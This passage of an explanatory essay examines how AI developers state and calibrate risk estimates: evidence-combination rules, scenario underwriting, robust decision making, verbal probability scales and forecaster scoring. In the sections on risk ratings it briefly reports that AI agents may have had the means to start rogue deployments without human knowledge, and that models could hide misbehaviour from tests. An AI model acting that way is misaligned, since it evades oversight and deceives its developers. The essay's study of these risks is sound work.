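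Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining evidence, then gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% confident that there will be no catastrophe, the same rule gives a belief of only 0.042. In this second case, Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. An analyst who had only the original two percentages could defend any of these results.

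Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied answers, and that when experts disagree, belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. People also have more practice estimating probabilities than estimating belief and plausibility. Any disaster that nobody has studied will have a plausibility close to 1, so plausibility is a poor way to rank such disasters.

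His practical advice does not depend on the combination rules. Besides a probability, policymakers should ask how strong the evidence is for the event happening and how strong it is against. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", would be much easier to interpret with those two answers. On its own, it could mean that the company had good evidence against the risk or little evidence either way.

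### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Both methods need a list of outcomes, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts of advanced AI do not have a complete one. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Anthropic's estimate for unlisted pathways to harm has to cover the last group, which no survey or test can measure directly.

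They propose a way to move events from the unimagined group into the imagined one. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Separate underwriters (people who price insurance) then estimate the catastrophe's yearly probability and the losses it would cause. An agency adds the result to the total, publishes it and orders another story.

Suppose a scenario has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a $1 billion loss, so it adds $1 million a year to expected losses. If analysts without a formal process had a 30% chance of thinking of it, they would leave out an average of $700,000 of that $1 million.

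Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent overreaction as well as complacency. A writer who has spent weeks writing about a vivid disaster may come to think it likely, while an underwriter can accept the story as possible and still give it a probability near zero. This works only if the underwriters are good at recognising improbable stories. Carpenter and colleagues assume this in their model but do not test it.

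The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to price hypothetical attacks. One scenario is a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and the wind speed. Because insurers mainly estimate their losses if the attack happens, the exercise is a better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating probability, which is the harder problem for AI.

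The process has other limits. Writers may keep varying familiar stories, and malicious people could learn from what the agency publishes. A misaligned AI system might also choose an action that no story covers, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret. The total covers only the risks the writers have imagined, however many stories they produce.

### Choosing an action that works across the range

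Sometimes a decision-maker can act well without settling on a probability. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* imagines an official who wants to halve a risk, whatever its size. An adviser who insists that the risk is exactly 27.45% doesn't help the official do that. The commenter recommends robust decision making, a method that RAND Corporation analysts developed for long-term policy.

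The method starts with the available actions instead of a forecast. Analysts calculate how each action would turn out under many different assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then improve the most promising actions and repeat the process. They often compare actions by regret, which is how much worse an action does than the best action under the same assumptions.

Suppose a fault that wipes customers' backups would cost $100 million, and the company's staff cannot agree whether the yearly chance of it is 0.01%, 1% or 10%. The company can release the agent as it is, spend $300,000 on separate backups that would prevent 90% of the loss, or delay for a year and give up $4 million in profit.

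| Action | Expected cost at 0.01% | At 1% | At 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $8.7 million |
| Release with separate backups | $301,000 | $400,000 | $1.3 million | $291,000 |
| Delay for a year | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $3.99 million |

Separate backups are never far from the cheapest choice, though they are not the cheapest if the chance is 0.01%. They cost less than a delay unless the chance is above 37%. The staff can therefore agree to reject a delay without deciding which of their three estimates is right.

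Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The last condition is strict. At a chance of 0.01%, the backups would fail it unless they had some other use, because they cost $300,000 and prevent an expected loss of only $9,000. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed also requiring that a policy do more good than harm if the risk is high.

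Robust decision making works well here because the company has a cheap action that prevents most of the loss. It helps less when every effective action is expensive. The result also depends on which assumptions the analysts try. If they had left out the 10% case, the largest regret from releasing the agent as it is would have been only $600,000.

### Safeguards for capabilities a developer cannot rule out

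AI developers already make some decisions this way. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of its models and their use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy requires a higher level of protection if a model has reached a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use such weapons.

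Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests. If a model does badly on one, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability, but a good score does not prove that it has the capability. Opus 4's results on biological weapons were mixed:

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | 2.53 times the score of the group without the model | Acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less; significant extra risk at 5 times or more |
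| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Capability ruled out below 0.5 and ruled in above 0.8 |
| Knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | At least 27 of 33 |

The planning trial, described earlier, was also imprecise. Each group had only eight to ten people, and each group's score had a margin of 13 points. If both scores were wrong by their full margins in opposite directions, which is unlikely, the ratio between them could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

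Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two reasons for acting early. Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. The protections required extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic said it might return to the earlier protections if further tests showed that those were enough.

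Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that existing tests do not strongly show that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. The tests do not rule it out either, so the research group considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified. It also pointed out that readers could not tell where the planning trial's thresholds came from. Five times a score of 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if scores are capped at 100%.

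OpenAI went further in December 2025 and adopted a precaution for models it had not yet released. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity capability. A "High" model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI took this precaution because its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

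Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), presented this planning assumption as a forecast. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025), kept the "as though". But both used the word "risk" where OpenAI had described a capability. OpenAI gave no probability of harm, and a model can be very capable of hacking yet add little risk if its safeguards work.

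The public can learn from a classification like Anthropic's that the developer's tests no longer exclude a dangerous capability, and which safeguards the developer has promised in response, but not how likely the capability is. One developer might apply safeguards unless it is 99% sure that a model is below the threshold, while another might require only 80%. The first would act on a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and the second would not act until the chance was above 20%, yet both would announce that they could not rule the capability out. The public learns even less about any particular model from OpenAI's assumption, because OpenAI applies it to every new model before anyone has tested that model.

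Neither announcement gave the chance that someone would try to misuse the capability, the chance that the safeguards would fail, or the harm that would follow. Anthropic did say it would remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it did not say how confident it would have to be.

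## Choosing between words, numbers and confidence ratings

A developer can state its estimate of a risk as a phrase such as "very low", a single number or a range, and can add a rating of how good the evidence is. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have used these formats for decades, and psychologists have tested how readers interpret them.

### One phrase, many odds

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours "should be considered a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to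 80% (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take twelve. He called the colleagues who resisted this "poets". They thought numbers would imply an exactness that no intelligence estimate could have.

Vague phrases continued to cause misunderstandings. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and President Kennedy went ahead with it. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

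### Scales that give each term a band

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current scale of probability terms dates from 2015. British analysts use a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

| US Directive 203 | UK probability yardstick | IPCC likelihood scale |
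|---|---|---|
| Remote, or almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
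| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 15% chance counts as "very unlikely" on the scale American intelligence analysts use, but not on the IPCC's. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, so analysts need not argue about whether a chance is 22% or 24%. The IPCC's bands overlap, which makes a 5% chance both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

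*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for probability ranges, especially when discussing risk with the public, and suggested the IPCC's terms as a reasonable default. These would help with questions such as whether a model will pass a given test next year, but much less with catastrophes, because the lowest term covers everything below 1%. Yearly chances of 0.9% and 0.0009% would get the same term, even though one is 1,000 times the other.

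Fields that deal with rare events split low probabilities into several bands. Aviation regulators call a type of failure "remote" if it happens between once in 100,000 and once in ten million flight hours. An aviation regulator and an intelligence analyst who both say "remote" may mean probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands. AI developers would need similar bands, each perhaps ten times as high as the one below, and would need to state the period each band refers to.

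### The IPCC's separate scale for evidence

A likelihood term doesn't show how much anyone knows about the subject. The IPCC therefore has a second scale, for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high". Its 2010 guidance tells authors to judge confidence from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and from how far experts agree. Robust evidence and high agreement give high confidence. These ratings are not probabilities, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 90%.

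Under the guidance, authors may use a likelihood term only if they can support a probability with statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. If they know only the direction of an effect, or its rough size, they state their confidence but not a likelihood. When they give a likelihood, they may omit the confidence level only if it is high or very high. They should present low-confidence findings only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them.

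Directive 203 also separates confidence from likelihood. It forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence, because someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may be unsure which word describes the attack.

METR (2026) in effect used both scales when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for automated research but judged the report's evidence for that rating inadequate. If a developer copied the IPCC exactly, "very low" would be a level of confidence on one scale and a level of risk on the other. Using different words for the evidence, such as "weak" and "strong", avoids this confusion.

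### What readers make of the terms

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people what probabilities they took from sentences in IPCC reports. Even with the official definitions to hand, people gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change.

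Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers' answers again tended towards 50% in all the samples. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each term in the sentence, readers gave answers closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between terms.

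Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) measured this benefit for Directive 203 in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*. They divided 924 people among four formats. On average, 32% of answers matched the official band when the terms had no definitions, and 66% did when the range followed each term in brackets, so about a third were wrong even in the best format. A link to the full table and a mouse-over pop-up made little difference, presumably because few people used them. An AI developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should likewise expect few readers to look it up.

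Words are especially poor at conveying small probabilities. European rules let drug companies call a side effect "rare" if it affects between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 patients information about a side effect in this range. Patients who read the word "rare" estimated their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those who read a number estimated about 2%, which was still far too high.

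Phrases can also push readers towards a decision. *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) reports that about nine in ten people recommended a headache treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". Readers take the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Similarly, "very low but not negligible" could describe the same probability as "very low" and still leave a reader more worried.

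None of these experiments concerned AI. The pull towards 50% suggests that the public may read "very low" as a higher chance than a developer intends, but nobody can measure the error until the developer says what probability it meant.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

A company may prefer a confident label because it fears readers will trust it less if it admits how little it knows. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, they presented facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some readers saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

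Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. With a range, readers can see how wrong the figure might be instead of having to guess from a phrase like "somewhat higher or lower".

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Two further studies, one using economic and environmental figures, also found that ranges had little effect. Vague statements that a number was uncertain could reduce trust in both the number and the source, although the effect varied between countries and subjects.

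These results support writing "between 0.01% and 1%" rather than "low, but with substantial uncertainty". However, they come from statistics that official bodies had measured or modelled, whose ranges were far narrower than this hundredfold one. Readers might also respond differently when a company describes the dangers of its own product.

### What "very low" and "low" mean in developers' reports

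Anthropic has put a verbal label on its misalignment risk at least four times in under a year:

| Report | Model in focus | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

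Anthropic does not give numerical ranges for these labels. thezvi, who reviewed the August report, did not think any strict definition separated "very low", "low" and "medium", so he called the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would have chosen "medium". Without ranges, readers cannot tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about what the labels mean. OpenAI's "High" rating for cybersecurity describes a capability and does not give a probability either.

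Anthropic's February report illustrates its likelihood terms with two examples but does not define them. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely checked what they did, the company would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did such work with little oversight, the company would consider it "highly plausible". The examples show which facts matter to Anthropic, but readers cannot turn them into odds. The report's summary also describes all four risks as "low", although the table just above it rates three of them as some variant of "very low".

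A verbal label can hide a large change in risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) judged Mythos Preview to be the company's best-aligned model so far but also riskier than any earlier one, because it was much more capable and worked with less supervision. The update still rated the risk "very low". If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.001% to 0.9% without changing the label.

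The event being rated also changed, from "catastrophic" outcomes in February to "significantly harmful" ones in April. If the second category is wider, the rating could go up without any change in the models. A numerical band would not fix this, because the meaning of a probability also depends on how the event is defined.

A developer can also change a label because it has become less sure of its evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It then changed its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But after the discovery, it thought it more likely than before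 that there were other gaps it did not know about.

Much of that revision from "very low" to "low" concerns how far Anthropic can trust its account of its own safeguards. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the change came from lower confidence and how much from a higher estimate of the risk. With a separate rating for evidence, the company could have reported that its confidence had fallen a good deal and its estimate had risen a little. The estimate should rise somewhat because undiscovered gaps in the safeguards are a source of risk.

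### "Plausibly" in METR's report

Reviewers use undefined words too. METR (2026) examined the evidence for itself and agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The two may still have had different probabilities in mind. The members of Kent's board had also agreed on a phrase, but the probabilities they meant by it differed by as much as 60 percentage points.

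METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a harder case. It covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. The executive summary gives no probability for either conclusion.

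A developer who calls a risk "plausible" could mean a 0.01% chance or a 1% chance, which call for different responses. Extra monitoring that costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a $100 million loss is well worth the money if the chance of that loss is 1% a year, but not if it is 0.01%.

In METR's defence, its sentence is mainly about what the agents were able to do, which METR could assess without estimating how likely they were to do it. But "plausibly" doesn't tell readers how sure METR was that the agents had this ability, and anyone deciding how much to spend on monitoring also needs the probability that agents would use it. METR could have given a rough range for either probability without giving the other.

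METR also expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to "increase substantially" within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, but because it gave no figure for "substantially", the second assessment may not show whether the forecast was right.

### The case for words

Kent's poets had reason to worry about false precision. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors was one in five billion, and its summary compared reactor accidents with meteor strikes. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's estimate for a core melting was too high or too low, but that the margins of error were certainly too narrow. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. An AI developer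 that published a risk estimate of "0.37%" would deserve similar criticism. Even a rounded figure hides how little anyone knows, which is why Lohn wants more than a single probability.

However, Lewis's group could find the fault because the study had published its margins of error. If the study had only called the risk "very low", the group would have had much less to check.

Vague terms also lose information that forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to the bands behind common verbal terms, including those that American intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals. But those questions had answers within about a year, and the forecasters had plenty of practice with similar ones. Nobody has shown that people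 can make equally fine distinctions about AI catastrophes, so a wide range is easier to defend than a precise figure.

Misquotation is another worry. If a company publishes a range of 0.01% to 1%, some journalists will write headlines about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and most of the discussion may focus on that number instead of the reasoning behind it. Journalists also misquote words, as when a headline presented OpenAI's planning assumption about cybersecurity as a forecast. A company can limit the damage by stating the range, the event and the period in one sentence that makes sense when quoted alone.

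The best argument for words is that people inside a company may not agree on a number. Anthropic wrote in February that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the risk from automated research, and the August report repeats the sentence. People who can't agree on a figure such as 0.1% may still agree that the risk from today's models is small. Anthropic could honestly publish that shared judgment in words, but a single figure would misrepresent its staff's views.

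Anthropic could also publish the individual estimates, which would be more informative than a label that everyone can accept. A label is also harder to prove wrong than a number, which is convenient for whoever publishes it. Anthropic may already have some of the material, since it says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritise.

### One rating rewritten

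In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating a range of probabilities and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They looked at how researchers test hiring software for bias and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Only one of the 21 common measures they examined could express uncertainty as a probability.

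Anthropic's February rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible", might look like this in their format. This is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented:

> We estimated the chance that misaligned actions by our models over the next twelve months will substantially enable a catastrophe, during that time or later, that kills at least a million people. Twenty staff members and outside reviewers gave separate estimates. The middle sixteen estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, and the average of all twenty was 0.4%, or one in 250. Our knowledge is weak because no such event has ever happened and our tests could miss misbehaviour that a model hides.

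The range here shows how far the assessors disagree. The truth may lie outside it, because all twenty could be wrong in the same direction. A decision-maker can multiply the average by the size of the harm. For readers who find 0.4% hard to picture, Wilson and colleagues suggest comparisons with familiar chances such as coin flips. The chance of getting eight heads in a row is about 0.4%.

"Weak" describes how much anyone knows, not how well the assessors did their job. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with little data can be better than one with plenty of data and hidden assumptions. They cite criteria from the risk researchers Flage and Aven: how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data exists, whether experts agree, and how well experts understand what they are studying. The sabotage estimate would do badly on data and probably on understanding.

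The same format works for the coding agent. From ten deletions in 1,000 test sessions, the company would report a deletion rate of 0.5% to 1.8% and call its knowledge moderate, because it had plenty of data but had not checked whether its test sessions resembled its customers' sessions. A customer with irreplaceable files could reasonably keep backups because of that rating, even if a 1.8% chance of a deletion seemed acceptable.

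## Checking whether stated ranges are calibrated

When a company gives a 95% range of 0.5% to 1.8% for file deletions, it implies that about 95% of such ranges from its staff will contain the true value. Checking this requires a record of many forecasts, because a single result is not enough to tell.

### Scoring a range

The simplest check is coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contained the true value. If she gives twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain the true value. Coverage alone is easy to game, because she could give eighteen ranges from zero to infinity and two so narrow that they would almost certainly miss, and reach 90% without knowing anything about the quantities.

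The interval score prevents this by counting width as well as misses. Lower scores are better. If the stated coverage is 1 − a, the score is:

score = width of the range + (2/a) × distance by which the true value falls outside it

For a 90% range, a is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses the result adds 20 points to the score. Suppose the company with the coding agent gives a 90% range of 2 to 10 for the number of serious incidents next quarter, and 14 happen. The range is 8 wide and misses by 4, so it scores 8 + 20 × 4 = 88. A range of 1 to 20 would have contained the result and scored 19, its width. If only six incidents had happened, the narrower range would have scored better, with 8 against 19.

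The penalty of 2/a gives the forecaster a reason to state her honest range. Suppose she considers raising the top of her range from 10 incidents to 11. She loses one point for certain but avoids losing 20 if there are 11 or more incidents, so the change is worth making if she thinks the chance of 11 or more is above 5%. She should keep raising the top until only about 5% of her probability lies above it, and lower the bottom until only about 5% lies below it, which gives her honest 90% range. If she narrows it to look confident or widens it to be safe, she should expect a worse score.

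For yes-or-no questions, forecasters mostly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 10% or 50%.

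A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 10% every time. Another gives 50% to twenty events, including the ten that happen, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.05 compared with 0.09 for the first. The forecasting platform Metaculus found that its best AI bot and its professional forecasters were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they were better at telling which events would happen.

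The Brier score works badly for very rare events. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% expects a score of 0.0099, and one who says one in a million expects 0.0100. The logarithmic score separates them much better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so if the event occurs, the first forecaster scores 4.6 and the second 13.8.

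### How often experts' ranges have missed

People's ranges are usually too narrow. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for 98% ranges on quantities such as American egg production. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 43% did. Another group gave 99.8% ranges and missed 40% of the time. Students who saw their scores and learned about calibration cut their misses from 34% to 19%, still nearly ten times the 2% their ranges implied.

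Experts make the same mistake in their own fields. In a 1970s test, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how much higher builders could raise a clay embankment before it collapsed, and each gave a 50% range. None of the ranges contained the actual height. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, that would happen only once in 128 such tests.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, a range he thought had an even chance of containing the true value. In 1941 he changed the value to 299,776, again give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, just inside the first range and far outside the second. If Birge's errors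 had followed a bell curve of the width he stated, a miss at least as large as the one in 1941 would happen about one time in 180. The measurements shared a systematic error that his stated uncertainty did not cover.

The US reactor safety study of 1975 put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about one in 20,000 a year. In 1978, before American power reactors had had a major core accident, Harold Lewis's group judged the study's margins of error too narrow. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American plants had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of such an accident by that date. One accident does not refute the estimate, but a 1982 review by engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also suggested the estimate was too low. They examined faults that plants had reported between 1969 and 1979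 and put the rate of severe core damage, a somewhat broader category than melting, at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. The industry thought this rate much too high, and Three Mile Island itself accounted for a good part of it.

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle differed even more. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. It lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 39% at the engineers' figure and less than one in a million at the managers'.

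Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. Around 2011, NASA analysts reassessed the programme using what three decades of flights had revealed about its faults. They put the risk at roughly one in ten for each flight up to Challenger, and about one in 90 by the end of the programme. At one in ten, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was only 8%, yet each safe flight had probably made the managers more confident. A developer could usefully score its managers' estimates separately from those of its technical staff.

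### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about human extinction. Nobody can score their estimates for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress badly surprised participants. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

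Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tournament does not show that experts are better forecasters in general. Both expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

The institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and most of the early results again show progress outrunning the forecasts:

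- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is imprecise.
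- In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes.
- Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI's AI solved one, on the equations that describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, as NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes.

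Some of the error on the last question came from its wording. Forecasters who gave low answers pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the early dates looked almost impossible however good the AI was.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such forecasts with what happened and concludes that few people other than the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and that those leaders had been only slightly so. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

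Other groups did better. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress, forecast AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that their median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%), too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%) and much too low on a hacking test (62% against 82%). They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three, which gave the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones and found that their forecasts, taken as a whole, had been about right.

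These misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than their number suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts think that, because AI capabilities tend to rise together, forecasters who underestimated progress from 2022 to 2026 may have made one large mistake rather than dozens of separate ones. Someone who wrongly expected progress to slow would underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and hacking alike. A developer's safety forecasts could also all be wrong at once if they all assume that the next model will be only slightly more capable than the last.

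AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on some questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public. On its index, always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and the public 62.8.

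In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute forecast that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI probably had, well inside the range. It cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in a separate contest, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

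Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that most of the benchmark's resolved questions have short time horizons. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for safety because a good record on next month's share prices does not show that a system can judge a risk over decades. Astral Codex Ten also notes that the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as people have.

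### Substitutes for events that may never happen

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Even if the second is right, there is a 50% chance that no catastrophe will happen in the next 69 years. Researchers therefore score people on other kinds of questions, each of which tests something different.

#### Warning signs

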